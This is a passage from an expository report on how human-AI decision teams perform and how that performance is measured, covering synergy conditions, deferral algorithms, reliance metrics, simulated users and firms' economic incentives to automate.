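| Similar strengths | 1.00 / 0.50 | 0.35 / 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Very different strengths | 1.15 / 0.35 | 0.20 / 0.80 | 0.45 |

The doctor's average error, the algorithm's average error and the weights are the same in both rows, but only the second row shows synergy. The general condition, for an algorithm that is at least as good as the person on average, is:

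(H − A) · E[w] < Cov(w, δₐ − δₕ)

H and A are the average errors of the person and the algorithm, and w is the weight on the person's judgment. For a given type of case, δₕ and δₐ measure how far the person's and the algorithm's errors are above or below their own averages. To beat the algorithm alone, the combination has to give the person more weight on cases where the algorithm does unusually badly compared with the person, and the weights have to follow this difference closely enough to make up for the algorithm's lower average error.

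It follows that there is no synergy if the weight is the same for every type of case, because the covariance is then zero, or if one side is at least as good as the other on every type. Synergy can still occur when both sides find the same cases hard. Donahue and colleagues give an example in which both make larger errors on the first type of patient, but the pair achieves synergy because the doctor is almost perfect on the second.

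In this model, whenever there is synergy, at least one type of patient does no better with the pair than with the doctor alone. If every type did better with the pair, the algorithm would have to be better than the doctor on every type, and the pair could not then beat the algorithm. In the second row of the table, the error for type 2 patients rises from 0.35 to 0.46. This is a serious fairness objection if the types correspond to sex or ethnicity.

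These results depend on the assumption that the pair's error on each type of case lies between the doctor's and the algorithm's. Numerical estimates can violate it. If the doctor grades a case 2, the algorithm grades it 4 and the true grade is 3, their average is right although both were wrong. A fixed weight can therefore produce synergy when the two errors cancel out. A discussion can also produce synergy if it leads to an answer neither side had at first.

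### Shared errors

In yes-or-no tasks, errors cannot cancel out like this. A reviewer who chooses between their own answer and the machine's can correct the machine only where they would have been right themselves. The most they can achieve depends on the correlation between the two sides' errors, ρ, which is zero if the errors are independent and rises as more of them fall on the same cases. The probability that both are wrong, where e is each side's error rate, is:

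P(both wrong) = eₕeₘ + ρ√(eₕ(1 − eₕ)eₘ(1 − eₘ))

If a person is 80% accurate, a machine is 90% accurate, and their errors are independent, the person is right on 80% of the machine's errors. A perfect choice between their answers would then give 98% accuracy. If their errors have a correlation of 0.4, the person is right on only 32% of the machine's errors, and the maximum accuracy falls to 93.2%. At a correlation of about 0.67, the person is wrong whenever the machine is, so even a perfect choice does no better than the machine alone. Real reviewers fall below these maximums because they don't know which of two conflicting answers is right.

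In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) try to calculate the correlation above which no rule that uses only the two answers and the confidence in each can beat the better of the two. They tested this threshold on 4,000 pairs, each made up of a person and an image-recognition model. Combining the two raised accuracy by an average of 4.2 percentage points for pairs below the threshold and 0.3 points for pairs above it. The second gain was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

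The principle is sound, but the published formula is little use for accurate systems. When both sides have the same accuracy, a, the threshold simplifies to a²/(1 − a). That gives 0.5 when both are guessing and 3.2 when both are 80% accurate, although a correlation cannot exceed 1. Guo and colleagues say the formula is exact only near chance level. They also write that near-perfect partners need almost uncorrelated errors, but the formula's threshold rises with accuracy. They suggest that shared errors explain why most experiments find no synergy, yet more than half of their own pairs fell below the threshold.

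Better evidence that people and machines make different errors comes from *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022), in which people and image-recognition programs classified 4,800 noisy images. The correlation between the confidence scores of a person and a program was about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two programs. The study also compared pairs of one person and one program with pairs of people and pairs of programs, and many of the mixed pairs beat both. This is the right comparison for an organisation that could buy a second program instead of employing a reviewer.

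Adding a person can improve a team of machines even when the machines are more accurate than the person. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested how well neuroscientists and language models could pick the real version of a study's abstract from two options. The models were slightly more accurate. A statistical formula combined the answers, giving more weight to confident ones. Adding a person improved every combination of models, and one model did better with a person than with a second model. Without the confidence weighting, teams with a person no longer reliably beat teams of models.

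Yáñez and colleagues chose test items and models that kept the gap between people and machines small, because they expected a far superior machine to gain little from a human partner. They used versions of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, and today's models are much stronger. In all three of these studies, a formula combined the answers, so nobody saw a right answer and then overturned it. The results show what a pair could achieve when a formula combines their answers, but a person who reviews the machine's output may achieve much less.

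### Deferral as an algorithm

Older deferral systems passed a case to a person whenever the machine's confidence was low. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) point out in *Predict Responsibly* that this ignores how accurate the person is. If a model is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment, but the doctor who receives its difficult cases is even worse at it, the model should answer despite its low confidence.

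Their method, called learning to defer, trains the model to minimise the errors of the whole system:

L = Σ [(1 − s) · machine's loss + s · person's loss]

The sum runs over all the training cases, and s is 1 if the system defers a case and 0 if the machine answers. The older method replaces the person's loss with a constant penalty, which in effect assumes that the person is equally good at every case. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) show in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* that the best rule for minimising wrong answers is to defer whenever the person is at least as likely to be right as the machine, given what the machine can observe about the case.

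Suppose again that a machine is right on 900 of 1,000 cases. It keeps the 800 cases where it is most accurate, getting 776 right, and defers the other 200 to a person. The machine would have got 124 of those 200 right. If the person gets 150 right, the system's overall accuracy rises to 92.6%. The person improves the result despite being only 75% accurate on these cases, well below the machine's overall 90%, because the machine would have been only 62% accurate on them. If the person got only 120 right, the system's accuracy would be 89.6%, slightly worse than the machine alone.

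Deferral prevents some of the errors that make review fail. On the 800 cases that the machine keeps, nobody can overturn a correct answer. On the other 200, the person can answer without seeing the machine's suggestion, which rules out over-reliance on it. But nobody corrects the machine's 24 errors among those 800 cases. Deferral is also unavailable where the law requires a person to decide every case.

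To train such a system, developers need the machine's input, the correct answer and the person's unaided answer for each past case. These data show who tends to be right on which cases, which avoids the difficulty that Peng and colleagues identified. Records of decisions that people made with the machine's help are a poor substitute, because they don't show what the person would have said alone.

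A computer cannot easily minimise the number of errors directly, so Mozannar and Sontag treat "defer" as one more possible answer and minimise a smoother function. For each training case, this function rewards the model for choosing the correct answer, and also for deferring if the expert was right. A model too simple to handle every case may fit all of them poorly if it is trained without regard to the expert. Training the model and the deferral rule together lets the model leave the expert's best cases to the expert and concentrate on those the expert does badly.

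Mozannar and Sontag prove that minimising their function leads to the best possible rule, but the proof assumes unlimited data and a model that can represent any rule. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) notes that functions of this kind lack a stronger guarantee, one that would hold when developers use only a particular family of models. Developers always do this in practice, so training may miss a perfect division of cases even if the family contains one.

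The assumptions about people are probably a bigger problem. Madras and colleagues assume that a person answers equally well however many cases the system defers to them. But a radiologist who receives only difficult scans may tire, or improve with practice, and the system would then need new data. Madras and colleagues also tested their method on simulated decision-makers, because data on real decisions were hard to obtain. Mozannar and Sontag used some real human answers for image classification but simulated the experts who read chest X-rays.

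### Whether synergy is the right goal

Where full automation is an option, the usual standard for a human-machine team is synergy, which means performing better than either the person or the machine alone. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that without synergy, it is unclear why a person should be involved.

The philosophical paper *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* argues that synergy should not be the gold standard. It objects that the concept lacks a developed theory of how people and machines combine their separate judgments, and that researchers can measure synergy only once they know the right answers, so it cannot help a doctor decide whether to trust her own judgment or the machine's about a current patient. Synergy is also purely relative. A person who is right 52% of the time and a machine that is right 55% of the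 time achieve it if they reach 58% together, which would be useless for most purposes. The definition also ignores the size of the gain and the resources needed to achieve it, so a tiny improvement counts even if it doubles the time each decision takes.

The paper proposes treating past synergy as one piece of evidence that a way of working is reliable. A patient or regulator deciding whether to accept a team's conclusions should also consider how well its developers validated the system, whether it works equally well for different groups and who monitors it. On this view, synergy is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliability. For example, a team in which the person always defers to a perfect machine is reliable, but it can't achieve synergy because it can't outperform the machine.

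This argument is persuasive for a patient, who needs to know whether to trust a result, but less so for a hospital deciding whether to pay for a reviewer. The hospital still needs to know whether there is a gain, and the objections about size and cost are reasons to measure it more carefully.

Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, considers a stricter standard than the usual test, which compares the pair with whichever side is better on average. Ferrario compares the pair with an imaginary judge who always picks the better of the two answers. For the person and machine with independent errors and accuracies of 80% and 90%, that judge would score 98%, so a pair that reached 95% would pass the usual test and fail Ferrario's. Any system that only chooses between the two answers, including every deferral system, must fail the stricter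 test because it can at most equal the judge. A pair that makes numerical estimates can pass, since averaging the two estimates may cancel errors.

Ferrario suggests that the stricter standard may suit high-stakes decisions. It is useful for measuring how much of the available improvement a team has missed. But the imaginary judge has to know the right answer in advance, which no real judge can do. For anyone choosing a system, the relevant comparison is still with the better of the person and the machine working alone.

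## How the performance of a human-machine team is measured

A human-machine team can score well because the person uses the machine's output wisely, or because the machine is good and the person rarely interferes. Accuracy alone doesn't show which is the case, so researchers measure the team's results, the person's reliance on the machine, how the two work together, and how much skill the person retains when working without the machine.

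### Results and baselines

Measures of a team's results include accuracy or quality, and the time and money the work took. Accuracy is easy to score when someone knows the right answer. For a report or a design, researchers usually need judges, who may disagree about what is good.

The same results can count as a success or a failure, depending on the baseline. In the study of heart traces that Campagner and colleagues analysed, clinicians with the machine's advice got 558 of 840 diagnoses right.

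| Baseline | Right answers | Clinicians with the machine, by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 498 | 60 more |
| Machine alone | 588 | 30 fewer |
| The better of the two answers in every case | 671 | 113 fewer |

A company selling the software could truthfully report that it improved clinicians' diagnoses, even though a hospital that was free to use the software alone would get 30 fewer right answers by involving clinicians. The last baseline is Ferrario's imaginary judge, whose score no team can achieve in practice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) proposes a more realistic upper limit, the best result that someone could achieve by combining the information in the person's and the machine's predictions.

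Researchers often convert results to Hedges' g so that they can compare experiments that use different scales. Hedges' g is the difference between two groups' average scores, divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups (the standard deviation). Researchers then shrink the result slightly, because small samples tend to exaggerate it. If doctors average 70 points alone and 75 with AI, and the standard deviation is 10, g is about 0.5. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average doctor with AI would do better than about 69% of doctors without it. Vaccaro and colleagues reverse the sign for measures such as time, where lower is better, so that a positive g always means an improvement.

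A value of g is a poor guide to practical importance. The same five-point gain gives a g of 1 if the standard deviation is 5, so the machine looks more helpful when the doctors' scores vary less. Vaccaro and colleagues also warn that putting speed, accuracy and creative quality on one scale doesn't make them equally valuable. Like any other measure, g depends on the baseline. In their 2024 review, the average g ranged from −0.23 when the team was compared with the better of the person and the machine to 1.14 when it was compared with the worse.

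Time savings are difficult to measure because people change what they do when a task gets faster. Suppose an analyst makes two charts a week, each taking an hour. With AI, a chart takes five minutes, and she starts making 30 a week. She saves less than two hours on her old workload. She seems to save 27.5 hours on her new one, but she would never have spent 30 hours a week on charts. The value to her is between these figures. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) use the term "Cadillac tasks" in *Formal Uplift* for work where the gain on new tasks greatly exceeds the gain in value.

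### The value of a human minute

A fair comparison also has to account for how much human time and computing each arrangement uses. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, call tests in which people and AI solve tasks together "centaur evaluations", a name borrowed from chess teams of people and computers. Such tests are still rare, partly because studies with people are slow and expensive. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game* summarises the results of a centaur evaluation as a production function:

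Y = f(K, L)

A team's performance can be written as Y = f(K, L), where K is the computing budget and L is the number of minutes of human time. Economists use the same form to relate a firm's output to its capital and labour. The person alone scores f(0, L), the machine alone f(K, 0), and the two together f(K, L). The marginal value of human time, ∂f/∂L, is the change in performance from one more minute.

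Suppose software handles 100 insurance claims and gets 80 right. If a person spends one minute reviewing each claim, the team gets 86 right, and with two minutes it gets 88. Each error costs the insurer $20, and 100 minutes of staff time cost $60. The first minute per claim is worth paying for because it saves $120 in errors, but the second saves only $40. The marginal value of review time can even be negative if the reviewer overturns more right answers than wrong ones.

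The insurer should also ask what it could gain by spending the $60 on computing instead. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues that a score at one fixed budget is unsatisfactory if performance keeps rising with spending, and that evaluators should report how much each additional dollar improves performance. A person may appear to add a lot only because the machine was tested with too little computing.

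The function's main weakness is that it treats all human minutes as equal. An expert's minute may be worth far more than a novice's, and a minute spent clarifying the task at the start may be worth more than one spent checking the answer. Thirty separate one-minute interruptions also disrupt a worker more than one half-hour session. An evaluator can account for these differences by estimating separate functions for different people and ways of working, but this requires more participants.

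In *CentaurEval*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) measured all three baselines for programming. They asked 45 students and recent graduates to attempt two tasks alone and two with an AI coding assistant.

| | Tasks solved | Average time | AI tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 18.9% | 53 minutes | 0 |
| AI alone | 0.7% | 60 minutes | 0.5 million |
| Together | 31.1% | 47 minutes | 2.2 million |

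This is clear synergy, but the AI scored low because the tasks were chosen to be hard for it. Luo and colleagues kept only types of task that their main model solved at most 5% of the time and other leading models at most 10%. They used models from mid-2025 and acknowledge that better ones may solve such tasks alone. The test can therefore measure how much people add where AI fails, but not how common such tasks are.

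The team also used over four times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) as the AI alone. That probably doesn't explain the gap, because the AI solved only 3.1% of tasks even with ten attempts at each. The times are harder to interpret because Luo and colleagues counted every failed attempt as 60 minutes, so a higher success rate automatically lowers the average. Their figures imply that successful solutions took about 25 minutes without AI and 17 with it at every level of difficulty, which is odd because hard tasks would normally take longer than easy ones.

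### Eight patterns of reliance

To find out why a team gains or loses accuracy, researchers can record whether the person's first judgement, the machine's output and the final decision are each right or wrong. This gives eight possible patterns, and the table shows how many of 100 invented yes-or-no cases fall into each.

| First judgement | Machine | Final decision | What happened | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
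| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Nobody corrected a shared error | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | The person rejected an error that both had made | 1 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | The person kept a wrong answer | 8 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | The person accepted a correction | 13 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | The person gave up a right answer | 5 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | The person resisted wrong advice | 6 |
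| Right | Right | Wrong | The person abandoned an answer that both had right | 1 |
| Right | Right | Right | Everyone was right | 58 |

The person's first judgement is right in 70 of 100 cases, the machine in 80 and the final decision in 78. The person accepts 13 of the machine's 20 errors, so the over-reliance rate is 65%. They reject nine of its 80 right answers, so the under-reliance rate is 11%.

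With the machine's help, the person gains 14 right answers and loses six, a net gain of eight over working alone. The team corrects seven of the machine's errors but gets nine answers wrong that the machine alone got right, a net loss of two.

Researchers disagree about whether to count the eight shared errors as over-reliance, since the person would have been wrong anyway. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 papers and found three approaches. Ten papers took the traditional approach of comparing only the machine's output with the final decision, which gives an over-reliance rate of 65% here. Another ten considered only cases in which the person and the machine initially disagreed, which gives a rate of five in 11, or 45%. The other two used a framework that names all eight patterns.

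The reason for looking only at disagreements is that, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes, nobody can infer reliance when the person and the machine agreed from the start. But this discards 68 of the 100 invented cases, including the one in which the person abandoned the right answer after seeing that the machine agreed. The labels can also mislead. Campagner and colleagues call accepting a correction "beneficial over-reliance", although most other researchers would consider it appropriate.

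A person can rely on the machine the right amount overall and still make many errors by relying on it in the wrong cases. In the table, the person sides with the machine in 18 of 32 disagreements, and the machine is right in 21, so the amount is nearly right. Yet 13 of the disagreements end in error. If the person had sided with the machine just as often, but only when it was right, there would have been three errors. Most of the errors therefore come from failing to tell good advice from bad, so telling this person to trust the machine either more or less would not solve the problem.

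Filling in the table requires asking people for a first judgement, which may change the result. People may become attached to an answer they have already given, and the extra step takes time. In many real systems, the person sees the machine's output immediately. Experiments on reliance may also be a poor guide to how experts behave, since 20 of the 22 papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed tested novices.

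### Awareness, workload, trust and teamwork

Process measures can reveal problems that haven't yet affected the results. For example, an operator who has lost track of what an automated plant is doing may perform perfectly until something breaks.

Situation awareness is knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. The best-known test is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The experimenter freezes a simulation without warning, blanks the screens and asks the operator questions, such as which two aircraft are on converging courses. Comparing the answers with the simulator's records gives an objective score. But the freezes interrupt the work, and they aren't possible with real air traffic. SAGAT also depends on memory, so it may underrate a controller who remembers little but knows where to find the information.

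Researchers usually measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire about mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well the person thinks they did. It is cheap and quick, but people usually complete it after the task, when they may not remember how their workload varied, and they interpret the scales differently. A low score is also ambiguous, because the machine may be helping or the person may have stopped checking it.

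Trust calibration is the match between how much people trust a machine and how reliable it is. Many researchers measure trust with questionnaires, such as the 12-item Jian scale from 2000. A trust rating alone doesn't measure calibration, because whether high trust is appropriate or dangerous depends on how reliable the machine is. It doesn't reliably predict behaviour either. Raees and Papangelis point out that someone may distrust a system but have to rely on it anyway. The National Academies committee found in 2022 that ways of measuring trust were multiplying, and that researchers still needed to establish which were reliable and valid. Comparing people's reliance on right and wrong advice, as in the table above, is usually more informative than a questionnaire.

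Communication is easier to record without disturbing the team. The anticipation ratio, a common measure, divides how often team members offer information by how often they ask for it. It would have revealed the problem in the simulated aircraft crew whose computer member made the others ask for what they needed. Analysing the content of messages is harder. *Measurement and Manipulation in Human-Agent Teams* (Hidalgo, Rebensky and colleagues, 2023) identifies more than 150 team measures and concludes that communication data are plentiful but need clear theory to interpret. For example, a team may be quiet because its members understand each other or because they have stopped cooperating.

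To measure recovery from errors, experimenters make the automation fail and time how long the person takes to regain control. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop recovery time. A person can take over quickly and still do the wrong thing, so a short time isn't necessarily good. Participants in an experiment may also expect a failure, unlike a pilot on an ordinary flight. The result depends heavily on which failure the experimenters choose, and nobody may have thought of the failures that matter most.

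### Skill with the machine removed

None of these measures shows whether people can still do the work alone after months with the machine, which was one of Bainbridge's main concerns. The obvious test is to measure people's unaided performance before they start using the machine and again later. Researchers need a comparison group that does the same work without the machine to separate the machine's effect from the effects of practice or ageing. The tests need different but equally difficult cases, so that people can't remember the answers.

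Skill loss can make a machine look more useful than it is. Suppose a doctor finds 80% of tumours alone and 88% with AI. A year later she still finds 88% with AI, but only 74% without it. A study that compared her current performance with and without AI would show a gain of 14 percentage points, but six of those points come from her loss of skill. She is only eight points better than before she had AI.

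Working with a machine can also improve a person's own skill. If the doctor's unaided score rises to 84%, the measured benefit of the machine falls to four points even though she has improved. Evaluators therefore need her original unaided score as well as her current one. Most experiments can't provide both over a long period, and Vaccaro and colleagues say that their pooled results don't establish effects on learning or skill retention.

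### A proposed set of metrics

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, argue that AI developers should report many of these measures alongside the usual scores for AI alone. They propose 13 metrics:

| Group | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Team task performance | Outcome quality, efficiency, robustness, innovation |
| Outcomes for the person | Satisfaction, skill enhancement, cognitive load, trust calibration, agency (a sense of control) |
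| Collaborative fluency | Interaction efficiency, shared awareness, adaptability, error resilience |

The weights would depend on the type of work. In decision support, for example, evaluators would emphasise trust calibration and whether people override the machine at the right times. For a person supervising an automatic system, evaluators would emphasise how many errors the person detects and how long they can stay attentive.

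Kulveit and colleagues suggest a first test in which software developers work on real problems from public code repositories. The test would compare a person alone, AI alone, a person working with AI in real time, and a person and AI working at different times. Participants would also solve separate problems without AI before and after the session. This would detect immediate learning, but a single session is far too short to detect gradual loss of skill.

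The proposal's flexibility is also a risk, because a developer who can choose and weight 13 metrics can probably find a combination that favours its product. Evaluators would need to settle the metrics and weights before seeing the results. The established measures of trust, workload and awareness are also impractical for a public leaderboard with hundreds of entries, because they rely on surveys or trained observers. Kulveit and colleagues hope that automatic measures from interaction logs can replace them, but acknowledge that someone must first show that the new measures capture the same qualities.

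### Simulated users

To reduce the cost, Kulveit and colleagues recommend three tiers of testing: AI alone for basic screening, AI with simulated people for quick improvements to the design, and AI with real participants before deployment. A simulated user is typically a language model told to play a person. It is cheap and available at any time, and it can repeat a test thousands of times.

A simulated user can also be easier to work with than a real person. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a benchmark in which an AI agent handles customer requests for an airline and a shop. In the study, 451 people played the customer in 165 tasks, and then 31 language models took over the role with the same agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

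Simulated customers tended to give all the relevant details at once and to stay polite when the agent made mistakes. One of the models, GPT-4o, was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people, and 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% for people. More capable models weren't consistently more realistic. In a small test, instructing a model to behave more like the real customers made some of its habits more lifelike but lowered its overall realism score from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. People scored 92.7 when Zhou and colleagues compared them with each other.

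The errors in simulated scores also vary, so evaluators can't correct them by subtracting a fixed amount. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), a study with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, found that simulated users made the agent look too good on moderately difficult tasks and too bad on hard ones. The agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the user. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, so a developer relying on them could miss that its product works badly for these groups.

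Simulated users also rated the agent higher than people did. The benchmark's automatic scoring is no substitute for human ratings, since participants in Zhou and colleagues' study considered 70.6% of the conversations it scored as failures to be successful. Some participants may have been mistaken, because a customer can leave satisfied without knowing that the agent changed the wrong booking.

Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulations for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check that the ranking of agents stays the same. This makes sense for customer service, where a conversation lasts minutes, but is less useful for a radiologist or a plant operator, whose fatigue and loss of skill develop over hours or years. Kulveit and colleagues say that current simulations probably underrepresent fatigue and cognitive biases, which are among the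 main reasons human review fails.

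## Why firms and AI researchers have incentives to leave people out

Human-machine teams are expensive to evaluate and can be expensive to run. A firm that employs reviewers pays for their time on every case. If it removes them, it saves that money immediately and may never learn how many errors they would have caught. Doing the work without reviewers may be cheapest, but some economists think that taxes, investors and the habits of AI research lead firms to automate more than is good for society.

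### The Turing Trap

In *The Turing Trap*, Stanford economist Brynjolfsson (2022) argues that an unregulated market rewards replacing workers too much and making them more capable too little. The title refers to Alan Turing's 1950 test of whether a machine could imitate a person so well that nobody could tell their answers apart. A machine that can imitate a worker can also replace one. The trap is that replaceable workers lose bargaining power and, Brynjolfsson fears, would then lack the political power to demand a share of the wealth that automation creates. He accepts that automation raises productivity, but thinks that technologists, executives and policymakers each have reasons to favour it that go beyond its benefits to society.

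Technologists have a reason to copy human abilities because doing so makes a convenient research project. A professor needs problems for graduate students that are new, useful and solvable, and anything people can already do is clearly possible and probably useful. Philosophers also gave researchers targets by claiming that computers would never do certain things, such as play chess or recognise speech. These incentives may explain university researchers' choice of projects better than companies' choice of products.

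An executive can replace a person with a machine in one task without redesigning the rest of the business, then measure the difference. Labour is the largest cost in most companies' budgets, and many investors prefer businesses that can grow without hiring. Brynjolfsson thinks this approach often misses larger gains. Amazon, for example, changed how people find and buy books, whereas putting robot cashiers in ordinary bookshops would have cut costs only a little. He also says that automating a whole job is hard, citing his 2018 study of 950 occupations, which found none in which machine learning could do every task. The study is too old to be strong evidence about current AI.

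Policymakers add to the incentive to leave people out through the tax system. In 2021 the top US federal tax rate was 37% on income from work and 20% on long-term capital gains, and investors could delay the capital gains tax until they sold. Brynjolfsson compares two ventures that each use AI to make $1 billion in profit, one with a thousand employees and one with none. The government collects much more from the first, because its workers pay income tax and both they and their employer pay payroll taxes. The example somewhat overstates the bias, because the first venture generates wages on top of the same profit and so has more income to tax.

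Taxes change a firm's choice between a person and a machine only when the two cost about the same. Suppose a reviewer earns $60,000, payroll taxes add $5,000, and software that does the same work costs $63,000 with no equivalent tax. The firm saves $2,000 by buying the software, but without the tax the reviewer would have been $3,000 cheaper. If the software cost $10,000, the firm would buy it with or without the tax.

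Firms also have an incentive to buy software rather than train staff to work well with AI, because trained staff may leave for a competitor. Brynjolfsson estimates that companies may need to spend nine dollars on training and other intangible human capital for each dollar they spend on machine learning. He would tax income from labor and capital more equally and have governments support training. He would not have officials decide which technologies help workers, because most technologies can either help workers or replace them.

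### Automation that saves little

Taxes can decide whether a firm automates when automating and employing people are about equally profitable, which is also when automation achieves least. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo model how automation displaces people from existing tasks, while new tasks that suit people renew demand for their work. Kulveit and colleagues note Acemoglu and Restrepo's warning that innovation skewed towards replacing people can hold down productivity growth as well as wages.

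A machine that saves a firm money can still be bad for productivity growth. In the tax example, the firm gained only $2,000 from its software, all of it because of the tax. If the reviewer's next job pays $50,000, she loses $10,000 a year. The engineers who built the software might instead have made something that let reviewers do more valuable work. Brynjolfsson similarly argues that if engineers had automated every job in ancient Greece, the Greeks would have had plenty of leisure and cheap pottery, but not modern medicine.

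This argument applies to small savings and is much weaker when savings are large. If software does a job equally well for a tenth of the price, customers can pay less and spend the difference on other things, which creates work elsewhere. Displaced workers may still lose, but the gain available to compensate them is much larger. Whether a particular case of automation is wasteful depends on how much it saves and what the workers do next.

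### What review costs a firm

A firm deciding whether to keep human reviewers can set the value of the errors they prevent against their pay. Using the earlier symbols, with a for the machine's accuracy, c for the share of its errors that a reviewer corrects and o for the share of right answers that they overturn, review is worth its cost if:

V · [c(1 − a) − o·a] > k

V is the cost to the firm of one error, and k is the cost of reviewing one case. Suppose a lender receives 10,000 loan applications a month. A review takes two minutes and costs $1, so reviewing them all costs $10,000. The reviewers correct half of the machine's errors and overturn 0.2% of its right answers.

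| Machine's accuracy | Errors corrected | Right answers overturned | Net errors prevented | Error cost at which review breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 500 | 18 | 482 | $21 |
| 95% | 250 | 19 | 231 | $43 |
| 99% | 50 | 20 | 30 | about $330 |
| 99.5% | 25 | 20 | 5 | about $2,000 |

The reviewers are equally skilled in every row, but employing them becomes harder to justify as the machine improves. If an error costs the lender $100, the lender has good reason to employ them when the machine is 95% accurate but little reason when it is 99% accurate.

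Suppose each error costs the lender $50 and the applicant another $400. With a 99% accurate machine, review would be worth paying for if the lender counted the full $450, but it counts only its own $50 and dismisses the reviewers. This is a more direct reason for excessive automation than the tax code, and it applies wherever customers or bystanders bear most of the harm. Making firms liable for that harm would correct this incentive without requiring them to keep human reviewers.

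Besides adding to payroll, human review delays decisions. An application that arrives in the evening may wait until morning for a two-minute review, and some decisions, such as whether to block a card payment, cannot wait. Staffing also becomes harder as the lender grows, since a million applications a month would require about 33,000 hours of review, or roughly 200 full-time staff. The lender could give each reviewer more to monitor, but their judgement might get worse. Gans (2017) considers this possibility in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* and sketches a model in which people oversee some situations and the machine has authority over the rest.

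The lender can also spend less by reviewing only the applications with the least certain machine predictions. If the 1,000 least certain predictions contain 60 of the machine's 100 errors, reviewing them costs $1,000 and prevents about 28 errors, so review breaks even at an error cost of about $36 instead of $330. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* describes a 2025 study by Agarwal and colleagues that reached a similar conclusion, that the best policy is to send people only the cases with uncertain predictions. Once the cases were divided this way, showing people the machine's prediction added little, partly because they made less effort when the prediction looked confident.

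### Reviewers who stop paying attention

The loan example assumes that reviewers work equally hard no matter how good the machine is. Athey, Bryan and Gans drop this assumption in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2020). In their model, a firm must choose among projects whose value nobody knows at first. The AI discovers their value with probability E, at no extra cost. An employee discovers it with probability e, which depends on how hard she works. The firm and the employee prefer different projects, and the firm decides in advance whether the AI or the employee has the final say.

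If the AI has the final say, the employee's work matters only when the AI has found nothing. As the AI improves, her work matters less often, so she puts in less effort. Athey and colleagues call this the temptation to "fall asleep at the wheel". An employee with the final say works at least as hard, because she can choose the project she prefers.

A simple version of the model shows how much this can cost. Let the firm gain 1 from its preferred project and α from the employee's, and let effort cost the employee e²/2, with a gain of 1 if the firm carries out the project she prefers. When the AI has the final say, she chooses e = 1 − E, and the firm's expected gain is:

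E + α(1 − E)²

If α is 0.9, a firm with no AI gains 0.90. With an AI that finds the answer 44% of the time, it gains only 0.72, because the employee's effort also falls by 44%. The AI has to find the answer 89% of the time before the firm gains 0.90 again, and below that rate the firm would be better off without it.

Letting the employee decide can reduce the loss. If she gets only half as much from the firm's preferred project as from her own, the firm with the 44% AI gains 0.80, because she works harder to avoid accepting the AI's choice. Athey and colleagues therefore suggest that a firm might use a less reliable AI, or one biased towards options that employees dislike, to keep employees alert. If the AI is nearly perfect, the firm should give it the final say and train it to replace people.

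These results depend on how strongly the employee's effort responds to the AI. Athey and colleagues prove that if the response is weak enough, or if the firm's and employee's preferences differ enough, a better AI always helps the firm. The model also leaves out pay. A firm could reward reviewers for the errors they find, or insert known errors to check their attention, which seems more sensible than making its AI worse. Athey told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) that organisations need to change how they motivate people when AI does part of their jobs.

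The AI in the basic model also either finds the answer or finds nothing. Real systems often give confident wrong answers, so an inattentive reviewer misses errors as well as opportunities. The firm may not notice, because a reviewer who approves everything looks as good as a careful one whenever the machine is right. The firm then pays for review it isn't getting, and an executive who discovers this may reasonably decide to remove the reviewer.

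### When full automation is efficient, and when partial automation is cheaper

Full automation is often the efficient choice, even when taxes don't favor it and executives aren't short-sighted. If human reviewers make the result worse or rarely change it, employing them raises prices and keeps skilled people from more useful work. Brynjolfsson notes that dull, dangerous and dirty tasks are often the first to be automated, and few people would want those jobs back.

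*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, by researchers at MIT and other institutions, gives a reason firms may still stop short of full automation. Software becomes much more expensive to improve as it approaches the accuracy a task requires, while the wages it saves rise more steadily. A firm should improve the software only while the next improvement saves more in wages than it costs.

Suppose inspecting products by eye costs a firm $100,000 a year in wages. Software that does 80% of the work costs $30,000 a year, and software that does all of it costs $90,000. The table gives the total cost of each choice for one firm and for ten such firms that share a system, assuming that extra users add no running costs.

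| | People only | 80% automated | Fully automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm | $100,000 | $50,000 | $90,000 |
| Ten firms sharing a system | $1,000,000 | $230,000 | $90,000 |

Partial automation is cheapest for a firm that develops a system alone. If ten firms share the system, full automation becomes cheapest, because all ten save on wages but the development cost is paid only once.

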